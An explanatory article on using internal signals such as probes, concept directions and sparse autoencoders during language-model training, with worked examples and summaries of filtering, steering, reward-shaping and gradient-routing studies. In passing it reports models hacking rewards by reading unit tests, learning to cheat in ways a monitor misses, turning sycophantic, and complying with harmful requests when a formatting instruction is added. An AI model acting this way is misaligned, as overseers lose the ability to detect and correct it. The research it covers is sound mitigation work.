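# Using internal signals in model training: data filtering, activation changes, loss and reward terms, and checkpoint monitoring

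## Internal signals and the stages of a training run

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training sets its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. To turn input text into a prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers can often tell from these numbers whether a text involves some concept, such as flattery, harmfulness or cheating on a test. An internal signal is a reading of this kind. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, developed such readings largely to examine models that were already trained. Researchers now also use them during training to choose the training data, alter the intermediate numbers, change what training rewards, or monitor the model as it changes.

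### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle, called a step, begins with a batch of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the tokens go through the network's layers in order, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a large language model, this list usually has several thousand entries. The last layer turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

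The loss then expresses the model's error as one number. For ordinary text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over the tokens. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The backpropagation algorithm works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. An optimizer then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest version of the update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, η is the step size and L is the loss. The next step starts from the new weights, so the same text now produces slightly different activations from the ones an existing detector was fitted to.

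Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. A checkpoint can also hold the optimizer's running records, which allow a run to resume where it stopped. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the later training stages of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The rerun saved checkpoints every 1,000 updates in some stages and every 200 in others.

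### Pretraining, fine-tuning, preferences and rewards

The cycle stays the same throughout a model's development, but the data and the loss change. Pretraining comes first and uses the most text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model was given a phrase to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then went on to add stray facts and fragments of web text. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

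That further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same next-token loss, but the text is now prompts with example responses for the model to imitate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. It treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and keeps a fixed copy of the starting policy as a reference. Let c be the logarithm of the policy's probability for the chosen response divided by the reference's probability for it, and let r be the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss for the pair is −log σ(β(c − r)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the policy ends up from the reference. At the start, the policy and the reference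 are identical, so c and r are both zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as c − r grows. The gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down with a weight proportional to σ(β(r − c)), so, as Lambert explains, the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly produce the largest updates.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second network fitted to human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes this loop and two common algorithms for it. PPO trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO compares each response with others in the same group. Training usually also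 penalizes the policy for drifting far from its starting point.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a run of this kind from end to end. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected data in a middle stage, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text it could handle. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. For the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The team released the data for each stage and all the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can study the model at different points in the run.

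Pretraining, SFT and ordinary DPO use text that exists before the run, so a developer can inspect it in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses during the run, so a developer can inspect them only after training has started.

### Why the loss is not enough

These objectives score the model's output without specifying how the model should produce it, and many different internal computations can produce the same output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two policies that pass a programming benchmark, one by solving the problems and the other by reading the unit tests. Both may earn the same reward. Backpropagation changes activations only in directions that locally reduce the error, so if two features reduce it equally well, the training objective gives no reason to prefer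 either.

Researchers call this gap underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a problem for machine learning in general. It can arise without any cheating. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the hypothetical example of a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the arithmetic and also makes the model talk like a pirate, because both changes help it predict the text. The essay describes current practice as guess and check, in which developers train, evaluate, adjust the set-up and train again. Goodfire sells interpretability-based methods, so it has an interest in describing the alternative as crude, but the pirate problem does follow from how the loss works.

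Fixing the data is often the right response, but Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, list cases where it may not be enough. An unwanted cue can appear with the correct label in every training example, which leaves no counterexamples to give more weight to. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, can emerge from a preference dataset even when no individual pair looks objectionable. And some behaviour, such as gaming the reward, appears only once reinforcement learning is under way.

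In such cases an internal signal can add the missing instruction, provided that the concept can be read from the model's activations and the reading is correct. A standing objection is that training against a detector may change the activations it reads without changing the behaviour. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the signal is used in training.

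### Three ways to read a concept

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for a concept. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model with its weights frozen, and records the activations at a chosen layer. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the activation at the last token as a summary of the whole text, put its coordinates on a common scale, and fit a logistic regression. The regression finds a weight for each coordinate and an offset, so that the weighted sum plus the offset is high for texts with the concept and low for the rest. With few labelled examples and many coordinates, some set of weights can often separate the two groups perfectly, and fitting without a penalty would then push the weights toward infinity. The researchers prevent this by penalizing large weights, and they use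 held-out examples to choose the strength of the penalty. They then convert the weights back to the original scale and divide the weight vector by its length, which gives a unit vector pointing in the direction that raises the probe's score.

The difference of means estimates a concept direction, which is how activations change when a concept is present, without a classifier. It is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Lambert describes an automated version for personality traits, the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025). A language model uses a short description of a trait to write pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and one meant to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the target model's average activations under the two kinds of prompt, measured at a chosen layer over the response tokens.

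A probe and a difference of means can give different directions from the same examples. A probe is trained to separate the two groups as accurately as possible, and the direction that does this may not match how activations shift with the concept. A good detector can therefore be a poor direction to train on. With the difference of means, if the flattering texts in the sample happen to be longer, the direction will partly reflect length as well as flattery.

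Unlike both earlier methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to name the concept first. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original activation from that list. It is trained to minimise the rebuilding error, with a penalty or other constraint that keeps most of the list at zero, while the language model stays frozen. Each entry in the list is a sparse feature, and each feature has its own direction, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains how researchers attach meanings to features afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly.

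Researchers can use sparse features to sort data before deciding what to look for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) runs an autoencoder over the chosen and rejected responses of a preference dataset and looks for groups of features that are more active in one set than in the other. A language model then drafts a description of each group, and a person judges whether training should teach the difference. Grouping helps because a large autoencoder tends to split one behaviour into several narrow features.

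All three signals can score a text. They can also supply a direction to add to an activation or remove from it, though a probe can do this only if it is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum.

### The arithmetic of a direction

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers. Flattering texts have the average activation (2.5, 3, 4) and other texts have (1, 1, 4). The difference of means is (1.5, 2, 0). Its length is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and dividing the difference by its length gives the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

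Now take a new text with the activation z = (2, 1, 5). Its projection onto v, written ⟨z, v⟩, comes from multiplying matching entries and adding up:

⟨z, v⟩ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2.0

This is the concept score. Flattering texts score 3.9 on average and other texts 1.4, so a threshold at the midpoint, 2.65, would classify the new text as not flattering.

To remove the direction, subtract that much of it:

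z − ⟨z, v⟩v = (2, 1, 5) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5)

The projection of the result onto v is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Removing the direction leaves the third number unchanged, along with anything else the model encodes at right angles to v. However, a typical unflattering text in this example scores 1.4, not 0. Removal eliminates all variation along v, including any variation among ordinary texts.

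Adding αv puts the direction back at a chosen strength α. With α = 3, the activation becomes (0.8, −0.6, 5) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (2.6, 1.8, 5), and its score is 3. With α = 2, it would be the original z. In practice, researchers often skip the removal and add αv to the original activation, which changes its score by α. A negative α lowers the score.

### Four places to use a signal

Developers can use internal signals in each part of the training cycle. Before the update, they can use a score to decide which examples to drop or relabel, or which single tokens to mask, which means leaving them in the text but out of the loss. Lambert notes that persona vectors can flag training samples whose activations differ from the base model's along the trait's direction.

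Some methods use a direction to change the activations during the forward pass. Concept ablation removes an unwanted direction from the activations while the model trains. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training and stops adding it afterwards. The rationale is that the weights need not learn what the addition already supplies.

At the end of the forward pass, a concept score can enter the loss or the reward. In the simplest form, the new reward is the old one minus λ times the score, so if λ is 0.1, a response with reward 1.0 and score 2.0 gets a new reward of 0.8. Reversing the sign encourages the concept. The activations used to compute the score may come from the model in training or from a frozen reader, an unchanging copy that reads the same text. A loss term can also target reliance, which is how much the model's decision depends on a concept. For example,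 a model that screens résumés could still represent an applicant's gender, as long as removing that information would not change its rating.

Finally, developers can use a signal to compare checkpoints. The comparison does not change the training update, so the run changes only if a person or an automatic rule acts on the result.

Bhalla and colleagues similarly group methods by whether they change data, activations or reward. They also include inoculation prompting, which changes the input by requesting the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and removing the request afterwards. This method can work without reading the model's internal signals.

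| Entry point | What the signal acts on | What changes | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, before the update | Training examples, preference pairs or single tokens | Which text counts in the loss, and with which label | Drop, mask or relabel data |
| Forward pass | Activations at one or more layers | What later layers receive, and through them the gradient | Add or remove a direction |
| Loss or reward | The number that training optimises | Which responses or internal dependencies training favours | Penalise or reward the concept |
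| Checkpoints | The record of saved models | The course of the run, if someone intervenes | Compare, pause or roll back |

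## Theory: what each entry point does to the update

Bhalla and colleagues describe three different methods as ways of cancelling one concept's share of the reward: dropping examples, adding a direction to activations, and subtracting a score from the reward. Their argument starts from a standard result about how a reward changes a policy when training also penalizes drift from the starting point.

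### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual drift penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a fixed prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability for response y, π(y) the trained policy's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training maximizes

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the price of drift. To find the maximum, define a new distribution:

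π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so the best policy is π*.

The best policy π* is the starting policy π₀ with each probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled. Bhalla and colleagues call this an exponential tilt. If the reward is a sum of contributions from correctness, politeness and flattery, the exponential turns the sum into a product, with one factor for each concept. They interpret each factor as a classifier. If qᵢ(y) scores how well response y shows concept i, and the reward is the sum of the log qᵢ(y), then π* is proportional to π₀ times the product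 of the qᵢ, each raised to the power 1/β.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each with an initial probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The plain response earns a reward of 1. The flattering response is no better but earns 1.5 because the raters like flattery. The multipliers are exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and exp(1.5/0.5) = 20.09, so the flattering response ends up with probability 20.09/(7.39 + 20.09) = 0.73. The extra reward for flattery contributes a factor of exp(0.5/0.5) = 2.72, which is also the ratio of the two final probabilities. A smaller β permits more drift. At β = 0.1, the same extra reward would raise the flattering response's probability to 0.99.

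### Cancelling a concept's factor

Explaining away is a term from probability theory. Wet grass suggests that someone ran the sprinkler, but much less strongly once we learn that it rained. Similarly, if something other than the weights already accounts for the flattery in the preferred responses, the update puts less flattery into the weights. In the formula, this corresponds to cancelling flattery's factor.

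Reward shaping does so directly, by subtracting λ times the flattery score s. If λs is 0.5 for the flattering response and 0 for the plain one, both earn a reward of 1 and keep a probability of 0.5. If λs is 1 for the flattering response, its reward drops to 0.5 and its probability to 0.27, so the policy is trained to avoid flattery. The score cancels the factor exactly only if it is on the same scale as the unwanted reward, and developers rarely know that scale in advance.

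DPO has no explicit reward, but it assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(reward gap). A gap of 0.5 means that the flattering response wins 62% of comparisons. Let d be the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability for the flattering response, minus the same quantity for the plain response. Ordinary DPO reaches its lowest loss on these pairs when βd = 0.5, so d = 1, which again gives the flattering response a probability of 0.73. Bhalla and colleagues add the gap in concept score inside the loss, which becomes −log σ(β(c − r) + λΔ). Here c and r are the log ratios for the chosen and rejected responses, and Δ is the chosen response's concept score minus the rejected one's. If λΔ is 0.5 when the flattering response wins and −0.5 when it loses, the added term accounts for the whole preference,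 and the loss is lowest at d = 0.

Filtering achieves the same result by changing the data. The flattering response wins about 62 of 100 comparisons. If a developer drops 24 of those wins, each kind of response wins 38 times, so flattery no longer predicts the label and DPO again settles at d = 0. However, the model may also lose something else it would have learned from the 24 dropped pairs. For a concept confined to a few words, Bhalla and colleagues suggest removing only those tokens.

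With steering, the cancellation happens inside the model. Suppose that adding the flattery direction to the activations raises the starting policy's probability of the flattering response from 0.5 to 0.73. If the training target is also 0.73, the steered model already fits it, so the average gradient is zero and the weights don't change. After training, the developer removes the direction and the probability returns to 0.5. Bhalla and colleagues define the concept score for steering as the log probability of a response with steering minus its log probability without. In the example, the two responses' scores differ by 1, and multiplying that difference by β gives the 0.5 of reward that came from flattery. To strengthen a wanted concept, a developer can steer against it during training, so that the weights have to change more to fit the training signal.

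### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which temporarily requests the unwanted trait, can serve the same purpose as a steering vector. The calculation is the same as for steering, except that it uses log probabilities under the request instead of under the vector. Drawing on work by Bigelow and colleagues (2025), Bhalla and colleagues treat the effects of prompts and vectors as additive. In their account, a prompt supplies evidence for the concept, a vector shifts the model's prior probability of the concept, and both add to the same log-odds.

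Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) sketch a similar theory in *Inoculation Prompting*, without reference to activations. They assume that training brings a trait to a level that depends on the labels or rewards but not on the prompt. If a prompt already brings the trait close to that level, training has little to add. The theory therefore predicts that prompts which elicit the trait more strongly will protect better against the model learning it. A developer can measure elicitation by sampling from the model before training. The best prompt would fully elicit the unwanted trait without affecting the wanted one.

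This also explains some failures, because a prompt that does not change the model's probabilities cannot cancel any of the update. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that their inoculation prompts often failed to elicit traits such as giving bad medical advice, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. They generated ten rephrasings of one prompt and kept the one that worked best, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

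Other evidence fits the account less well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under a system prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system prompt, the trained models did not show emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow from training on narrow harmful data. They readily showed it when the system prompt was "You are evil", and showed some of it even with prompts about writing code. If the training prompt had cancelled the factor completely, the weights would have learned nothing about the trait. These models apparently did learn it, but they show it mainly in certain contexts.

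### Testing the account on steering

If a vector or a prompt explains a trait away, adding it should make the training data easier to predict, which lowers the loss. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026, from Goodfire and the MATS research programme) tested this on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training responses written in an "evil" persona. Before training, the average loss per response token was 3.70. Inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36, while preventative steering at the study's usual strength raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same length did. Yet both methods worked about equally well. A language model rated how evil the trained model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores were 91.7 for unprotected training, 31.6 for inoculation prompting and 33.3 for steering.

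The loss result therefore supports explaining away for prompts, but steering at this strength needs a further explanation. Grant and colleagues find part of it in the gradient. If the same vector v, at strength α, enters at every token position t, the chain rule gives

dL/dα = Σₜ ⟨∂L/∂zₜ, v⟩

where zₜ is the activation at position t. So as the strength rises, the loss first falls, then reaches a minimum where this sum is zero, then rises. Before the minimum, gradient descent favours more of the trait direction, and beyond it, less. In the experiment the minimum was at a strength of 0.75, while the usual strength was 2.

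Suppose steering goes past the minimum in the two-response example and raises the probability of the flattering response to 0.90, above the 0.73 that training moves it toward. Training then lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to 1. If the change in the weights adds to the effect of the vector, removing the vector leaves log-odds of −1.20, or a probability of 0.23, which is below the original 0.5. This would explain why steering can weaken a trait that the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training a strongly evil model on evil data, steering left it 61 points less evil than unprotected training did. Inoculation with a rotating set of three prompts made a difference of 0.7 points.

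They also edited the gradient directly, without steering. Over one epoch of training, forcing the gradient's component along the evil direction to oppose the trait cut the trait score from 90.0 to 0.5, while setting the component to zero cut it only to 89.6. This is consistent with Goodfire's warning that simply projecting a concept out of the gradient fails, because the data still push the model toward the concept and it learns another way to express it. Reversing the component explains only part of steering's protection. When they removed the component during steering, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the level without protection.

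### When concepts are not independent

The separation into one factor per concept assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. This can go wrong in two ways, which need different remedies.

The score may also pick up a concept that the developer wants to keep. Suppose raters also reward warmth by 0.5, and the flattery detector gives warm, unflattering responses the same score as flattering ones. Subtracting the score then also cancels the reward for warmth, and a warm response that should have risen to 0.73 stays at 0.5. A filter, or a steering vector built from the same examples, would have a similar effect. This is a realistic worry, since Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training entangled concepts as different as morality and grammar. A detector that better separates warmth from flattery would reduce the problem.

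It would not help if the concepts interact in the reward itself. For example, flattery might add 0.5 to the reward of a correct answer but 1.0 to the reward of a wrong one, because pleased raters check less carefully. Subtracting 0.5 everywhere still rewards flattery in wrong answers, and subtracting 1.0 penalizes it in correct ones. Since no constant amount cancels both bonuses, the developer would need a score that also takes correctness into account, or better labels.

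The derivation also describes the optimum, and a real run may stop before reaching it. A multiplier cannot raise a response's probability if it starts at zero. Bhalla and colleagues note that if a concept is too rare after SFT, later training can hardly teach it without damaging other capabilities. For steering and prompting, they assume interventions small enough to change log probabilities predictably, which may not hold for strong steering.

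The tilt describes only how probable each response is, so cancelling flattery's factor does not specify what the model uses internally to choose its response.

### Expression and reliance

Fel and colleagues address this by treating a rule about a concept as a constraint on training. The model should minimize its task loss while keeping a violation ω, measured from its activations, below some tolerance. In practice, training minimizes a single sum:

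total loss = task loss + λω

A larger λ enforces the rule more strictly, but no finite value guarantees that the violation will be below the tolerance. The framework is useful because ω can measure two quite different things.

Expression is how much the concept appears in the model's outputs or activations, and reliance is how much a decision depends on it. In the résumé-screening example, a rule against expressing gender could forbid the model from mentioning gender or even representing it, while a rule against relying on gender only requires the rating to stay the same when the applicant's gender changes. A reader can see that a résumé mentions gender but can't tell from the text whether the rating depends on it. Measuring reliance requires looking at how this particular model turns its activations into a rating.

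A model may also need to represent something that it should not express. To refuse harmful requests, for example, it has to recognize harm while expressing none in its answers. Training it to stop representing harm might remove the information it needs to refuse.

### Attached and detached scores

For expression, the simplest violation is the average concept score of the model's own responses. Fel and colleagues give a general version that adds up costs over the tokens of a response. With a single score s per response, its gradient has two parts:

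∇ω = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. The first part comes from changes in the probabilities of responses, as gradient descent makes high-scoring ones less likely. The second part comes from changes in the score of a given response. It exists only if the score is computed from the model being trained and gradients flow through the score.

Suppose half the responses are flattering and score 2, while the rest score 0, so the average score is 1. Training could halve that average by making flattery half as common, or by changing the activations so that flattering responses score 1 but are just as common as before. The gradient can push toward both changes if the score is attached. Detaching the score, so that backpropagation treats it as a fixed number, leaves only the push to make flattery less common.

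Reinforcement learning algorithms treat rewards as constants, so a probe score added to the reward is normally detached. In SFT the text is fixed, so an expression penalty on the activations for that text has a gradient only through those activations, and detaching the score would remove all of it.

The reader still changes after detaching because each update changes the model's weights for other reasons, so the same response can score differently at the next step. A frozen reader always gives the same response the same score, but the policy can still learn to write flattering text that the reader fails to detect. With either kind of reader, the first part of the gradient rewards low scores, and how well those scores indicate behaviour depends on the detector's accuracy.

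### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues split the model at a chosen layer. The earlier layers, called the encoder, produce an activation z. The later layers turn z into a single number, the readout s(z), such as an applicant's rating or the preference of one response over another in DPO. The violation is the average of a squared reliance measure, so positive and negative dependence both count. Fel and colleagues compare seven such measures, three of which show the main differences.

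The gradient measure is ⟨∇s(z), v⟩, the rate at which the readout changes as the activation moves along the concept direction v. Gradient-times-input multiplies this rate by how much of the direction is present:

⟨∇s(z), v⟩ × ⟨z, v⟩

The shuffle measure gives the activation another example's concept value and compares the two readouts:

s(z − ⟨z, v⟩v + ⟨z′, v⟩v) − s(z)

Here z′ is the activation of the other example. In the résumé case, this replaces one applicant's gender value with another's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, if v captures gender and nothing else.

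The earlier example can illustrate all three measures if the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) now stands for gender. The activation is again z = (2, 1, 5), so its gender value ⟨z, v⟩ is 2. If the rating is a weighted sum with weights w = (1, 0.5, 0.2), its gradient is w everywhere. The gradient measure is then ⟨w, v⟩ = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and gradient-times-input is 1 × 2 = 2. Swapping in another applicant's gender value of 3.5 raises the rating from 3.5 to 5.0, so the shuffle measure is 1.5. With weights of (0.8, −0.6, 0.2) instead, ⟨w, v⟩ is zero and so are all three measures, because the rating doesn't depend on gender even though the activation still contains it.

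Fel and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for any readout of the form ⟨w, z⟩ + b on fixed activations, as long as the concept value varies between examples. All the measures are zero exactly when ⟨w, v⟩ = 0. If at least one of the best solutions to the task meets that condition, the penalty selects such solutions for any positive λ. If the task cannot be solved as well without the concept, λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and reliance on the concept.

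The measures behave differently when the encoder is also training. Gradient-times-input contains the factor ⟨z, v⟩, which the encoder can shrink, so training can lower the penalty by no longer encoding gender along v. A developer who wants to keep the concept readable can treat that factor as a constant, as with a detached score. The plain gradient measure has no such factor, and for a readout built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and block negative ones, it sends no gradient to the encoder. It requires differentiating a derivative (double backpropagation), whereas the shuffle needs only a second evaluation of the readout. Because the shuffle makes a finite change, it can also detect dependence that does not show up in the slope at one point. All of these measures constrain only the direction v, so the encoder may learn to encode the same concept along another direction.

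The linear case also shows how a reliance penalty differs from the forward-pass methods. If training adds αv to every activation, every rating rises by the same amount, α⟨w, v⟩. The offset b can absorb that amount, so the best weights w do not change. When the developer removes the vector after training, all ratings fall equally, and any dependence on gender remains. Steering can therefore lower the average level of a trait without changing what the readout relies on. If training instead removes the direction v from the activations, the component of w along v has no effect on the loss and receives no gradient. That component keeps its initial value and affects ratings again unless the removal stays in place after training. Real networks are not linear, so the effect of steering on them has to be tested, but there is no general reason to expect it to remove reliance.

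### Editing the gradient

Developers can also control which weights an example changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies parts of the backward pass by example-specific values, usually 0 or 1, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Chosen examples then update only a chosen part of the network, which developers can delete after training. Cloud and colleagues found that this part also tended to take up related material that nobody had labelled, an effect they call absorption, which filtering cannot provide. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masked the gradients of weights instead of activations. With imperfect labels, this removed a model's biology knowledge and damaged other knowledge less than filtering did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to pretraining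 at up to 5 billion parameters, with results close to those of filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to reinforcement learning. Responses that a monitor flags update only a removable set of added neurons, and the monitor never affects the reward. On an arithmetic task with an 8-billion-parameter model, a reward penalty eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor could detect, but the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of responses. With routing, the rate was 1.6% after the added neurons were deleted. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings where penalties fail, and they warn that useful skills can end up in the deleted neurons. The monitors in these experiments were simple rules, but a concept score could replace them if it separated good responses from bad ones accurately enough.

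## Retraining experiments: removing or relabelling data chosen by an internal signal

In the earlier two-response example, dropping 24 of the 62 comparisons that flattery won was enough to stop DPO from learning it. In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which comparisons to drop. Researchers can use a concept score to find candidates, but a high-scoring example may resemble the behaviour without having caused it. To test whether the high-scoring examples caused the behaviour, researchers score every training example, drop or relabel the highest-scoring ones, and retrain from the same checkpoint with the same settings. They then compare the new model's behaviour with that of a model trained on the unedited data and, ideally, with that of models trained after random edits of the same size.

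Each comparison takes a full training run and requires the original data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of open models that came with all three.

### A habit that OLMo 2 learned from DPO

After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 almost never complied with the harmful requests in the study. After DPO, it still refused nearly all of them in their plain form, but sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a company post about the same study, describes a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO checkpoint always refused the plain request, but complied in 95% of samples when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". Most prompts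 had a much weaker effect. Across 120 prompts of this form from a dataset of real conversations, each sampled 100 times, the average rate of harmful responses was 7.63%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it was 25%.

Nobody deliberately added this behaviour to the data. The Allen Institute built the 378,341 preference pairs by sampling responses from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response to each prompt became the chosen one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. A compliant answer to a harmful request could therefore be chosen over a refusal if GPT-4o graded it higher.

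To trace the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had the language model Grok write 8,000 harmful requests. Both checkpoints answered each request 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity. For 150 requests, only the DPO checkpoint with the formatting instruction gave any toxic answers. For each of these requests, they took a harmful answer from the DPO checkpoint and a harmless one from the SFT checkpoint, ran both through the SFT checkpoint, and averaged the layer 20 activations over the tokens of each answer. The behaviour vector b is the harmful average minus the harmless one, averaged over the 150 requests.

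As a check, they added b to the activations of the SFT checkpoint. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction but hardly changed on requests without one. So b captures something narrower than harmfulness in general.

Each preference pair gets a vector d in the same way: the average activation over the chosen response minus the average over the rejected one, again from the SFT checkpoint. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, where ‖b‖ is the length of b:

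score = ⟨b, d⟩ / (‖b‖ × ‖d‖)

Suppose b = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. A pair with d = (1, 1, 0) scores 7/(5 × 1.41) = 0.99, and a pair with d = (2, 0, 4) scores 6/(5 × 4.47) = 0.27. The second pair's projection onto b is nearly as large as the first's (1.2 against 1.4), but its score is much lower because most of the difference between its two responses is unrelated to the behaviour. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of the score.

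The five highest-ranked pairs in the real dataset scored between 0.57 and 0.59. In each, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Some of the top pairs were fairly mild, including a request for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In the lowest-ranked pairs, which scored around −0.6, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied, so training on the dataset encouraged both compliance and refusal.

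### Dropping and swapping pairs

Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with random selection and two other methods. LESS, a gradient method, trains a small adapter on 5% of the data and looks for pairs whose loss gradients align with those of the 150 harmful examples. The other method used GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of every chosen and rejected response, then ranked pairs by the difference. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, which was 7.63% with the unedited data.

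| Ranking | Drop 3,000 | Drop 12,000 | Drop 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradient method (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

Dropping the 30,000 pairs closest to the behaviour vector, about 8% of the dataset, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. Dropping 30,000 random pairs had little effect, so the pairs closest to the vector included ones that were causing the behaviour.

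When dropping 3,000 pairs, however, both other methods worked clearly better than the behaviour vector. At 12,000, the gradient method matched the vector for dropping and did much better for swapping. The vector had a slight lead when swapping 3,000 pairs, but otherwise did best only at 30,000, where dropping by gradient became less effective again. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity gets noisy for examples unlike the target, but they did not test this.

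Chance may also play a part. The confidence intervals, of about half a point or less either way, include variation between prompts but not between training runs. The three random filters ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, so the 0.75-point gap between the vector and the judge at 30,000 is weak evidence that the vector ranks pairs better.

The reduction from the targeted swap also overstates the benefit of targeting, since swapping 30,000 random pairs achieved nearly half of it. Random swaps weaken everything that DPO teaches, so they probably leave the model closer to the SFT checkpoint, which hardly ever complied. The side effects fit this explanation. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the score fell from 72.5% to 68.2% after the targeted swap and to 68.5% after the random one, towards the SFT checkpoint's 53.8%. Refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, rose from 6.8%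 to 11.2% and 10.8% respectively, towards the SFT checkpoint's 14.4%. Dropping the same pairs instead of swapping them left the GSM8K score at 72.9% and raised XSTest refusals to 9.2%.

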